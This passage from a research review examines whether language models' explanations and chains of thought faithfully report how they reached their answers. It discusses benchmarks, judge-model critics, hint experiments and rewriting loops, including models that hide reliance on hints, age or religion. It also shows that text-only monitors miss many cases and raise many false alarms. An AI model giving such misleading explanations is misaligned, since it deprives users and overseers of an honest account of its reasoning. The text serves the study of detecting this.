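Cohen's kappa deals with the same problem by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. The critic in the example agrees with the labels on 85 explanations: the 15 it rightly flagged and the 70 it rightly left alone. Someone who flagged 25 explanations at random would on average hit 5 of the 20 unfaithful ones and spare 60 of the 80 others, for an agreement of 65. With p₀ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

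κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

### Reasoning that experts labelled

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label over 1,000 chains of thought. The questions came from four existing tests: logic problems from the Chinese civil service examination, questions that invite common misconceptions, algebra word problems, and difficult biomedical questions. Four models wrote the reasoning: two small open ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two stronger commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

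The two experts first labelled every text separately. They then discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, checked each other's labels, and discarded any cases they still could not settle. Their final kappa was very high, between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject, but it reflects their agreement after these discussions and removals.

Shen and colleagues then compared eleven ways of detecting the unfaithful texts. Two were baselines, a random guess and a measure of how predictable the wording is. Five tested whether the explainer's answer changed when they added a mistake to the reasoning, removed steps from it, cut it short, paraphrased it, or shuffled the question's answer options. Two tracked the probabilities that the explainer gave to its words as it wrote. The last two were judge models. One looked for errors step by step, while the other read the whole text and decided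 whether it reflected how the explainer had reached its answer.

One of the two judges had the highest F1 in 15 of 16 combinations of explainer and subject. The exception was Gemini's biomedical answers, where the method of removing steps had an F1 of 66.7 and the whole-text judge had 42.5. The table gives the whole-text judge's F1 throughout.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
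|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.7 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 54.7 |
| Common misconceptions | 69.7 | 76.1 | 52.6 | 50.9 |
| Algebra | 67.8 | 73.3 | 54.5 | 41.6 |
| Biomedicine | 79.2 | 69.2 | 50.6 | 42.5 |

Shen and colleagues report that the judges typically score between 65 and 77, but in their own table half of the whole-text judge's scores are below 65, and seven of its eight scores for the commercial models are below 55. A critic with precision and recall of 42 per cent misses more than half of the unfaithful explanations, and more than half of its flags are wrong.

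They also conclude that stronger models write more deceptively plausible reasoning, which is harder for a judge to see through. This may be true, but lower F1 scores don't establish it, because F1 also falls when unfaithful explanations become rarer, even if the judge is just as good at telling them from sound ones. Suppose a judge catches 80 per cent of unfaithful explanations and wrongly flags 20 per cent of sound ones. If 35 explanations in 100 are unfaithful, it makes 28 correct flags and 13 false ones, and its F1 is 74. If only 10 in 100 are unfaithful, it makes 8 correct flags and 18 false ones, and its F1 is 44.

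The random baseline shows that something like this happened. On algebra, its F1 was 37.4 for Llama's texts and 10.1 for GPT-4o-mini's, and writing quality can't explain that gap because it doesn't affect random guesses. The kappa results are mixed. On the logic questions, the judge agreed with the experts most on GPT-4o-mini's reasoning (0.59) and least on Gemini's (0.30), with the two small models in between. On algebra, it did better on both small models. Kappa also tends to fall when unfaithful cases are rare, so the mix of cases may partly explain even the algebra result.

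A weak judge does much worse. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* reports the balanced accuracy of two judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, so random guessing would score 0.5. The two judges scored between 0.44 and 0.67 across the four subjects, and three of their eight scores were below 0.5. A detector that read activations averaged about 0.74 over these subjects and one further dataset, but the comparison is uneven because the detector had learned from labelled examples and the judges had not.

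### What the experts could see

The experts had no access to the explainers' inner workings either. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a model's real reasoning path, so they labelled eight signs, which they call observable signals of unfaithfulness. The most common was skipping a necessary step (24 per cent of the unfaithful cases), followed by focusing on support for the chosen option while neglecting the alternatives (20 per cent).

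So the experts were also text-only critics. They would have had to give the two loan models' rejections the same label, since the texts are identical, even though one model relied on income and the other on age. The benchmark therefore measures how closely a model agrees with careful human readers. Methods that rerun the explainer may lose points for detecting something the experts couldn't see, so the benchmark favours judges that read text. The judge's instructions also described unfaithfulness in much the same terms as the experts' guidelines, which gave it a further advantage.

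Some of the labels are debatable even as readings of the text. One question is what the word "coma" originally stood for. The model traced the word to the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it had never stood for anything, and got the answer right. The experts marked the reasoning as unfaithful on the grounds that it overturned earlier steps without explanation. But it doesn't seem to have overturned any, since a word borrowed from Greek is not an abbreviation.

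In another case, a model had to pick an ethnic group whose members love dancing. It chose the Irish, but the correct answer was that there is no group in which everyone loves dancing. The experts judged its explanation unfaithful because it "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". They may be right, but the text doesn't show whether the model chose its answer before it wrote the argument. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) argues more generally that human evaluation of faithfulness assumes people can tell how a model reached its answer, when its computation is essentially opaque to them.

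The experts also labelled reasoning unfaithful more often when the answer was wrong. By the paper's own counts, they did so for 204 of 393 texts with wrong answers (52 per cent) and 185 of 790 texts with right answers (23 per cent). Part of this difference may be real, since a model that can't work out the answer may be more likely to produce a made-up argument. But Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) point out in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* that the experts plausibly knew which answers were wrong when they labelled the reasoning.

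Angdembay and colleagues checked how much of a judge's success the correctness of the answers could explain. They had GPT-4o-mini score each of 1,303 labelled texts for how unfaithful it looked, without showing it the correct answers. The judge reached an AUROC of 0.782. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5. A rule that labelled the reasoning behind every wrong answer unfaithful reached 0.703, using the answer key but not the text of the reasoning.

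They then split the texts by whether the answer was right, so that the judge could no longer use correctness as a clue. The judge scored 0.830 on texts with right answers and 0.679 on texts with wrong ones. It can therefore do more than spot wrong answers, but it is much weaker at telling an honest mistake from an invented justification. In the version of the labels Angdembay and colleagues used, 69 per cent of the unfaithful texts had wrong answers, so the judge was weakest on the group that contained most of the unfaithful texts.

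The 69 per cent figure is unstable, since the counts in the original paper give 52 per cent. Between the paper and the public release, the number of unfaithful texts with right answers fell from 185 to 107, even though the whole set grew. Angdembay and colleagues could not recover the earlier labels to check whether their results would hold with them.

Their study also casts doubt on one test that reruns the explainer. The test removes each written step in turn and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. A large change should mean that the model relied on its written reasoning. Against the experts' labels, the test's AUROC was 0.349, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it tended to rate unfaithful texts as more faithful than faithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem also recovers its answer when a step is missing, while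 a model justifying a borrowed answer does not.

To check whether the human labels were to blame, Angdembay and colleagues built a second set without them, from cases where a hint had changed the answer and the reasoning didn't mention it. The test pointed the wrong way there too, with scores of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because the genuine reasoning in that set came from problems the models had solved unaided, where removing a step should make little difference. Still, running a test makes a critic reliable only if the test changes something that distinguishes the two explanations.

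### Errors planted in sound solutions

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, avoided debatable labels by planting the faults themselves. They took 450 model-written solutions to mathematics problems from a public collection in which people had marked every step, choosing only solutions whose steps had all been approved. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it still looked like mathematics but no longer followed from the earlier steps. For example, it changed "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", or changed an instruction to add 19x so that it said to subtract it.

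The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and DeepSeek-V3.1. In the easier task, a judge received the solution up to a given step and decided whether that step followed. In the harder one, it received the whole solution and had to identify the faulty step or report that there was none. Each judge also did both tasks on the untouched solutions, to measure its false alarm rate.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
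|---|---|---|---|
| One step: broken steps caught | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| One step: false alarms on sound steps | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: reported an error somewhere | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: named the right step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: false alarms on sound solutions | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most broken steps, but it also wrongly flagged nearly three times as many sound steps as either of the other two judges. Because a judge that flagged every step would catch all the broken ones, Mittal and Arike subtract the false alarm rate from the detection rate. By this measure, o4-mini ranks first at 81.6 points and DeepSeek-V3.1 last at 65.1.

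False alarms rose sharply when the judges read whole solutions, because a longer text gives them more opportunities to find fault. If o4-mini judged 13 steps separately, the median length here, with a 10.4 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each, it would flag about three-quarters of the sound solutions. It actually flagged 40 per cent. A few of those complaints may be justified, since the people who approved the original steps can miss errors too.

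Even when a judge correctly reported an error, it often named the wrong step. Scores for naming the right step were 26 to 33 points lower than scores for reporting an error. Only about a third of GPT-4.1's misplaced reports, half of DeepSeek-V3.1's and a quarter of o4-mini's fell within two steps of the real error. All three judges tended to name a step that was too early, perhaps because they stopped at the first one that looked suspicious. If the explainer uses these reports to correct its explanation, a judge that names the wrong step directs the correction at a sound one.

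The broken steps that o4-mini caught contained far more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed. It missed more of the steps that used procedural words such as "let", "cancel" or "substitute". A model can spot a changed number or sign by comparing it with the line above, but it has to understand a sentence to find the error in it. This is discouraging for checking explanations of loan or hiring decisions, which consist almost entirely of sentences.

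For a third task, Mittal and Arike removed 10, 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the middle steps instead of altering them, and had the judges rate how complete the reasoning was from 0 to 4. With 70 per cent removed, the ratings still averaged 2.95 from GPT-4.1, 3.29 from DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2.91 from o4-mini. With 10 per cent removed, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the top rating to 95 per cent of the solutions.

The judges' scores were clearly higher than the reference scores, which averaged 2.17 at the highest level of deletion. But GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores too, this time given the complete solution and a list of the missing steps. There is no sign that this favoured GPT-4.1 as a judge, since o4-mini's scores were closer to the reference average at every level. Still, the size of the judges' error is known only relative to one model's scores. A mathematician might also consider some of the deleted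 steps too obvious to write out.

Mittal and Arike think the judges mistook fluent text for complete text. An example in *FACT-E* (2026) is consistent with this: a model gave two chains of thought similar scores, although one had a broken link in its reasoning. More generally, the claims in a reasoning text can sway the model that judges it.

All three judges are more than a year old, and newer models would probably catch more of these errors. The benchmark would still test whether they can spot faulty logic, not whether they can tell when a model misreports how it reached its answer. If a model subtracted 19x where it should have added it, and wrote that down, its explanation is faithful even though its mathematics is wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 has the opposite fault, because each step is valid but the model did not add the numbers that way.

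The deleted steps are also easier to notice than the omissions that matter most in an explanation, because the next line of the proof no longer follows. If a loan model explains a decision without mentioning that it used the applicant's age, the rest of the explanation still makes sense. Judges that overlook missing steps in mathematics are therefore unlikely to do better on omissions of this kind.

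### How many of the flags are right

The usefulness of a 92 per cent detection rate with 10.4 per cent false alarms depends on what share of the explanations are bad.

Suppose a company checks 1,000 explanations and 100 of them contain a broken step. At o4-mini's rates on single steps, the critic catches 92 of the 100 and wrongly flags 10.4 per cent of the 900 sound ones, or about 94, so about half of its flags are wrong. At DeepSeek-V3.1's rates, it catches 95 bad explanations but wrongly flags about 266 sound ones, over 170 more than at o4-mini's rates. About three quarters of its flags are then wrong.

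If b is the share of explanations that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then the share of flags that are right is

b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f).

With o4-mini's rates held fixed, about 90 per cent of flagged explanations are bad when half of all explanations are bad, 50 per cent when a tenth are, and 8 per cent when one in a hundred is. When bad explanations are rare, the number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, f, so lowering f improves the reliability of a flag more than catching the last few bad explanations does.

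Most explanations have more than one step, so the rates for whole solutions are more realistic. At those rates, o4-mini catches 94 of the 100 bad explanations and wrongly flags about 364 of the 900 sound ones. Only about one flag in five is right, and the critic will have named the wrong step in some of the bad explanations.

With these rates, the critic is much better suited to choosing which explanations to recheck than to making the final judgment. In the single-step case, only 8 of the 814 explanations it leaves unflagged are bad. Someone who rechecks only the 186 flagged explanations will find 92 of the 100 bad ones with less than a fifth of the work of rechecking them all. That person needs a better method than the critic's, such as looking up a record or rerunning the explainer. If the company instead withdrew or rewrote every flagged explanation automatically, about half of the explanations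 it withdrew or rewrote would have had nothing wrong with them.

The example optimistically assumes that a hidden cause is as easy to catch as a broken step in algebra. Nobody can calculate the same figures for hidden causes from these benchmarks, because one benchmark's labels are based on visible signs and the other benchmark's faults are logical.

### Three measurements of the same texts

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, found that deciding whether a text discloses the cause of a model's answer is not simple, even when researchers know the cause because they planted a hint. He classified in three ways each of the 10,276 cases from his hint experiments in which a text hint had changed a model's answer.

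The first method, which took the least computing, searched each text for 38 word patterns, such as a mention of what the professor suggested, and counted 74.4 per cent of the texts as faithful. The second ran the same search, then passed the texts without a match to a panel of three judge models, which decided by majority. It counted 82.6 per cent as faithful. The third used the judge from those experiments, Claude Sonnet 4, which checked whether each text openly depended on the hint and counted 69.7 per cent as faithful. The gap between the panel method and Sonnet was wider for DeepSeek-R1, where the panel method counted 94.8 per cent as faithful, 20 points more than Sonnet did.

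The overall figures hide much larger disagreements about particular hints.

| What the hint claims | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model chose this option earlier | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| A tag in the prompt gives this option as the key | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
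| The automatic grader expects this option | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

For the professor hint, the two methods agreed on 1,149 of 2,034 texts, or 56.5 per cent. But the panel method called nearly every text faithful and Sonnet called just over half faithful, so they would agree on about 53.7 per cent by chance. The actual agreement is less than 3 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 46, which gives the kappa of 0.06. In 883 of the 885 disagreements, only the panel method called the text faithful.

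A typical disputed text mentions that the professor suggested B, then describes the model analysing the chemistry carefully and also arriving at B. The word search counts this text as faithful because it mentions the professor. Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because it doesn't present the answer as depending on the professor's hint. Young considers both readings defensible.

Which test is more useful depends on the reader. Even a bare mention of the hint helps someone looking for possible influences. But the explanation will mislead someone who wants to know why the model answered B. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim that it arrived at B independently is probably false. Faithfulness concerns what produced the answer, so Sonnet's stricter test measures it better for these texts.

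Sonnet was more lenient than the panel method, however, on the hint hidden in the prompt's metadata, where it counted more texts as faithful. In Young's example, a text describes D as fitting the "expected format", and Sonnet treats this as an indirect reference to the tag that contained the answer. Sonnet could find this disclosure because it had information about the tag, but an ordinary reader without that information would learn nothing from the phrase.

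Two methods can also give similar overall rates while disagreeing about many individual texts. For the grader hint, the rates were only 3 points apart, but the methods disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 texts. The rates were close because disagreements in one direction mostly cancelled those in the other. This might not matter to a company comparing overall rates, but it would matter to a user with a single explanation, because there is an almost one in five chance that the verdict depends on the method chosen.

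The choice of method changes which models look most faithful, even when the explanations are the same. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve models under the panel method, at 98.9 per cent, but seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3 per cent. OLMo-3.1-32B came ninth under the panel method and third under Sonnet. A developer choosing a model for its honest explanations could therefore pick a different one depending on the method. Young had no human labels for these texts, so his data can't show which ranking is more accurate.

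## Experiments in which a critic's feedback is used to rewrite explanations

An explainer can also use a critic's comments to improve its explanation. The explainer writes a first version, the critic comments on it, and the explainer rewrites it. The two may repeat this for several rounds.

Suppose a critic reads the loan model's rejection and points out that the explanation doesn't mention the applicant's age. Adding a sentence about age makes the explanation more faithful if age influenced the decision and less faithful if it didn't. A critic that has only the text can't determine which is the case.

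### Two models in the loop

*Cross-Refine* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of the loop with two separate models. The explainer answers a question and explains its answer. The critic decides whether the explanation needs work, writes feedback, and then suggests an explanation of its own. The explainer rewrites its explanation using both the feedback and the suggestion. The researchers compared this with Self-Refine, an older method in which a model improves its work using only its own feedback.

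In one example, the explainer was asked, "Where would you borrow coffee if you do not have any?" and chose a convenience store. The critic objected that this misunderstood the nature of borrowing, and the explainer corrected both its explanation and its answer. The correction is useful to someone who wants the right answer, but it doesn't explain why the model first chose the store. A faithful explanation of the new answer would also have to mention the critic's objection, which produced it.

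Wang and colleagues tried Qwen2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B in all nine pairings, including each model with itself. The tasks were answering commonsense questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and checking health claims against a document. Two of the automatic scores compared the rewritten explanation with one written by a person. For a third, another language model looked for mistakes and deducted points for them.

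Most pairings beat self-feedback on the commonsense and inference tasks, but critics from a different model mostly did worse than self-feedback on the health claims. Wang and colleagues suggest that these general-purpose models knew too little medicine to give good advice, and that bad advice can make an explanation worse. Llama3 and Mixtral together were an exception, beating self-feedback on all three health scores.

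These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a second model, because Self-Refine also lacks the step in which the critic suggests an explanation. When one model played both roles in Cross-Refine, it beat Self-Refine on every health score, so the extra step can help without a second model. Compared with this same-model version, using a different model as the critic improved some commonsense scores and worsened others.

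The critic's suggested explanation also strongly influenced the final text. Wang and colleagues measured how close in meaning each rewritten explanation was to the explainer's first version and to the critic's suggestion. In 22 of 27 combinations of models and task, it was closer to the suggestion. When Qwen2 rewrote its explanations of inference problems using Mixtral's feedback, the similarity was 0.66 to Mixtral's suggestion and only 0.19 to Qwen2's first version, where 1 means the same in meaning. The user would then be reading something close to Mixtral's explanation of Qwen2's answer, even though Mixtral had no access to how Qwen2 reached that answer.

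Wang and colleagues also asked people to rate "perceived faithfulness", meaning whether an explanation contained hallucination or misinformation. These ratings measure factual errors, so they can't show whether Cross-Refine made explanations more faithful to the model's process.

The ratings are also weak evidence about factual errors. The study used only ten questions from each of two datasets. Each explanation had two raters, whose agreement was modest (0.45 and 0.39, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). On commonsense questions, Llama3's score rose from 0.50 with self-feedback to 0.75 or 1.00 with an outside critic, while Qwen2's fell from 0.75 to 0.50. Raters scored the health explanations slightly higher than the commonsense ones, and Wang and colleagues suspect that raters without medical knowledge accepted whatever sounded plausible.

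### The word-insertion test

Testing whether rewriting improves faithfulness requires rerunning the explainer. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that later studies often use. It is much like the hint experiments, but the tester adds an ordinary word to the input instead of a sentence that names an answer.

1. A model reads that a man in a black suit is playing an instrument, and has to say whether "A tall person in a suit" follows from this, contradicts it, or neither. It answers "neither", because not all men are tall.
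2. The tester inserts a word, making it "A tall person in a *blue* suit", and asks again.
3. If the answer stays the same, the tester discards the case. Here the answer changes to "contradiction".
4. The tester checks whether the new explanation contains the inserted word. The model's explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which leaves out "blue", so it counts as unfaithful.

The score is

unfaithfulness = (cases where the word changed the answer and the explanation omits it) / (cases where the word changed the answer).

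If 1,000 insertions change 100 answers, and the explanations for 55 of those answers omit the inserted word, unfaithfulness is 55 per cent. The other 900 insertions don't affect the score.

Atanasova and colleagues warn that an inserted word may act indirectly, by making the model attend to another part of the input, though they expect this to be rare. They also don't think passing the test proves an explanation faithful, because the test covers only one reason among many. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) objects that random insertions produce text unlike anything in natural data. The check for the word is also crude, because an explanation that calls the word irrelevant still counts as mentioning it.

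### A model that criticises itself

Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, applied this test to SR-NLE, a loop in which a single model answers a question, explains its answer, criticises the explanation and rewrites it. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: commonsense questions, inference problems, and pairs of sentences in which one sentence violates common sense. GPT-4o wrote 20 insertions for each question, giving 240,000 trials across the four models. The insertion changed the answer in about 22,800 trials, and the score is calculated only from these.

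The models went through three rounds of feedback and rewriting. The answer stayed fixed, so unlike in the coffee example, the models could not repair an explanation by changing the answer.

Wang and Atanasova compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the model commented in free text on whether the explanation reflected its actual reasoning. In the other, it received a list of the five input words that had mattered most to its answer. The researchers identified these words by asking the model to score the input words, by reading off its attention weights (internal numbers that indicate how much it drew on each word), or by using integrated gradients, which estimate how much each word contributed to the answer.

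The models' first explanations omitted the inserted word in 54.81 per cent of cases, averaged over all models and datasets. The table shows this rate after rewriting.

| Feedback | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text critique | 50.64% | 47.58% |
| Five words, from asking the model | 39.01% | 37.23% |
| Five words, from integrated gradients | 38.80% | 36.30% |
| Five words, from attention weights | 38.48% | 36.02% |

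The free-text critique helped little. Wang and Atanasova also tested a method without critique, in which each model wrote 20 explanations and the most typical one was kept. This brought the figure down to 49.74 per cent, and three rounds of critique improved on that by only about two points. For Falcon on the inference problems, the score after critique was slightly worse than the score for the first explanations.

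The word lists look far more effective. At face value, the result also shows how much a critic gains from access to the model's internals, because attention weights and gradients come from inside the model, while the free-text critique comes from reading the explanation.

### What the score rewards

However, the test counts mentions of words, and the feedback gives the model words to mention. The rewriting prompt tells the model to work the important words into its explanation "naturally and fluently", so a model that follows this instruction passes the test whenever the inserted word is on the list.

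Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that an explanation that repeats the whole input word for word gets a perfect score of 0 per cent unfaithfulness. It mentions every word that changed an answer, but also every word that didn't, so the reader can't tell which words mattered. A list of five words comes closer to repeating the whole input. Wang and Atanasova found that the score kept improving as they lengthened the list from one word to nine, as one would expect if the benefit came from mentioning more of the input.

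A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an input contains 15 words that might plausibly go on the list, and the feedback picks five of them at random. The inserted word will be on the list a third of the time. If the explainer always uses the listed words and keeps everything it had mentioned before, a third of the omissions disappear, and unfaithfulness falls from 54.8 to 36.5 per cent. Random words carry no information about what influenced the model, yet they could produce about the same result as Wang and Atanasova measured. The 15 is a guess, and small models don't always follow instructions, so the close match doesn't prove that the lists in their experiment were uninformative. But the experiment had no control with random words, which would have shown how much of the gain came from choosing the right ones.

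The explanations also grew longer from round to round, and a longer text is more likely to include any given word. Wang and Atanasova argue that length can't be the main cause of the improvement, because the free-text critique lengthened explanations more than the word lists did but helped less. This is a good reply to the objection about length, but it doesn't answer the objection about mentions, because a critique can add many words that don't come from the input, while a word list adds exactly the kind of word that the test checks for.

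### Scores that also count false mentions

A better score must use the cases the original test discards. Readers can learn what mattered from an explanation only if it mentions influential words more often than words that made no difference.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, propose a simple version called phi-CCT. It is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each insertion: whether the word changed the answer, and whether the explanation mentions it. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of answer-changing words that the explanations mention and omit, and let *c* and *d* be the same numbers for words that changed nothing. Then

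φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

The score is 1 if explanations mention all the influential words and no others, and 0 if they mention influential words and other words equally often. Repeating the whole input no longer helps, because it mentions every word, whether influential or not.

The two scores can disagree about a rewriting experiment. In an invented example, the tester has 100 insertions that changed the answer and 100 that didn't.

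| | First explanations | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 45 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Other words mentioned | 15 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Unfaithfulness on the original test | 55% | 36% |
| φ | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The original test shows a large improvement. But the rewritten explanations mention 19 more words that had an influence and 19 more that had none, and a mention is now a slightly less reliable sign of influence.

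The 2024 paper's own correction, the Correlational Counterfactual Test or CCT, also takes account of how much each word mattered. A word that moves the probability of an answer from 49 to 51 per cent can change the model's choice, while one that moves it from 1 to 49 per cent may not, although it had far more influence. The CCT therefore measures influence by the total variation distance,

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

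where P and Q are the probabilities of the possible answers before and after the insertion. It then correlates this distance with whether the explanation mentions the word. In one example, Llama 2 70B reads about a carriage pulled by four horses and has to say whether the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifts the probabilities by 0.7, and the model explains that the horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny. A large shift together with a mention raises the score.

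The correction can reverse a result. When Llama 2 70B answered first and explained afterwards, it omitted the influential word in 24.1 per cent of cases on commonsense questions and 29.3 per cent on inference problems, so its commonsense explanations looked more faithful. On the CCT, however, they scored 0.083, close to zero, against 0.411 for the inference problems. The commonsense explanations tended to be wordy and to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words had influenced the answer.

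In their later study of 62 models, Siegel and colleagues found that the original score explained only 6 per cent of the variation in the CCT, compared with 92 per cent for phi-CCT. Many apparent differences in faithfulness were due to length, since longer explanations mentioned more of the influential words but also more of the irrelevant ones. A fall in the original score is therefore very weak evidence of greater faithfulness. SR-NLE's gains may still hold up under a better score, because these figures compare different models, tasks and prompts, not the same explanations before and after rewriting. Wang and Atanasova could have measured how often the rewritten explanations mention irrelevant words by running the loop on a sample of the roughly 217,000 insertions that left the answer unchanged.

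### Asking a model which words mattered

The most surprising SR-NLE result is that the models reached 37.23 per cent when they named the important words themselves, only about a point worse than with attention weights. Wang and Atanasova conclude that language models can identify the important parts of their own reasoning. That would be convenient, since anyone can ask a model a question, while reading attention weights requires access to its internals.

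But a model could also produce a good list without knowing anything about itself. An unexpected adjective stands out in a short sentence, and any reader asked for the five most important words might include it. The test can't distinguish this from self-knowledge, because mentioning the adjective improves the score in both cases. All three methods scored within 1.3 points of each other, which could mean that they all found the words that really influenced the answer, or that the explainer benefited from almost any sensible list.

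Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a word into a question and asked the model to say, yes or no, whether the word had changed its answer, which it had in half of the cases. Before any special training, the correlation between the model's replies and the truth was −0.013 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.110 for Qwen3-8B, which is close to guessing. When the insertion was a biased hint, such as a teacher's opinion, the correlations were 0.036 and 0.032. Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the four models in the SR-NLE experiments.

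This counts against the idea that such models can identify which words influenced their answers, though not decisively. Ranking the words in a question is a different task from judging whether one word reversed a decision, and a model might be better at ranking. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also reports some evidence of self-knowledge from another kind of test, in which a model's own explanations helped to predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Still, it is more likely that the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were picking out conspicuous words than identifying the ones that influenced them.

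In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited inputs to reverse their own decisions, as Llama 2 did with the CV. When the prompt guided the model with a rationale, its edits became smaller and closer to what people would have chosen, but they reversed the decision less often. So extra guidance can make a self-explanation more convincing but less accurate about the model's behaviour.

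### The missing experiment with a separate critic

No experiment published in 2026 appears to combine rewriting guided by a separate critic's feedback with a test that measures the result by changing the explainer's input. Cross-Refine used a separate critic, and SR-NLE used a test of this kind. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that reviews attempts to improve faithfulness, describes the recent ones as self-refinement. It warns that these methods depend on feedback or labels from particular proxy scores, so they can't guarantee that an explanation matches the model's internal computation.

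An older system, *FaithLM* (2024), comes closest. One model answers a question and a second model writes the explanation. A third model rewrites the explanation to mean the opposite, and the system adds this to the question and asks the first model again. The more the answer shifts, the higher the explanation scores. The system then gives the second model its earlier explanations and their scores, and the second model writes a new one to score higher. This repeats until the answer flips or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

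For example, a model says that the positive poles of two magnets can't pull each other closer, and explains that similar poles push each other away. When the system adds the statement that similar poles pull each other closer, the model changes its answer to yes. The explanation gets a high score, but any model that accepts the statements in its prompt would now say yes, however it had reached its first answer. The score shows that the explanation is relevant to the answer, but not that it describes the cause. The test works better for the loan model. If the rejection was really because of age, adding a statement that the income is high enough should leave the decision unchanged, and the false explanation that the income was too low would score badly.

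*REFLEX* (2025), a fact-checking system, has the different aim of making the explanation consistent with the verdict, which it does by adjusting the model's activations. It does not address whether the explanation describes how the model reached the verdict.

Even an experiment with a separate critic and the word-insertion test would need more than one measure. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, improved models on one faithfulness score at a time and measured the effect on the others. Among four scores based on altering the chain of thought, improving one also improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons. When they optimized models' answers to respond to mistakes inserted in the reasoning, results on a test with harmless paraphrases got worse in 8 of 12 cases. They did not try the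 word-insertion test, but there is little reason to expect gains on it to carry over to other measures more reliably.

The missing experiment would give the same explanations to critics with different access, rewrite them using each critic's feedback, and count how often the rewrites mention influential words and irrelevant ones. One group of explanations would get random words as feedback. The results would also depend on which words are inserted. A text-only critic from another model could probably do quite well on words like "blue", because anyone who has read that the man's suit is black can see why "blue" would change the answer. Siegel and colleagues similarly note that if a problem has one natural solution, an explainer trained to write what people find plausible may name the right factors without reporting its own process. The text-only critic's guesses would be much less reliable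 for a word that sways the explainer for no good reason, such as a religious affiliation on a loan form.

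## Critics that run tests or check explanations against a record

A critic that can rerun the explainer can remove a religious affiliation from a loan application and check whether the decision changes, rather than guess at its influence. But an application contains many details, and the critic still has to choose which ones to test.

### An automated search for unmentioned factors

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin and colleagues had language models choose the details. Their search, which produced the result about religion, needs only the explainer's inputs and outputs.

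1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 applications and lists factors that might influence a biased person, such as gender or tone. It doesn't see any of the explainer's answers.
2. For each factor, another model writes two versions of an application that should differ only in that factor. To vary gender, for example, it may change the name and pronouns. A further model looks for edits that changed something else as well, and the search drops those factors. This check removed 42 per cent of the candidates.
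3. The explainer answers the original applications. If it cites a factor as a reason in more than 30 per cent of its responses, the search drops the factor, because the explainer is already open about it.
4. The explainer decides on both versions of a sample of applications. The search drops the factor if the explainer cites it in more than 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision flipped.
5. The search tests whether the flips go mostly in one direction. It repeats the last two steps on larger samples until it has a clear result, the factor looks hopeless, or the applications run out.

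The test in the last step is simple. If a factor turns *b* rejections into approvals and *c* approvals into rejections, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

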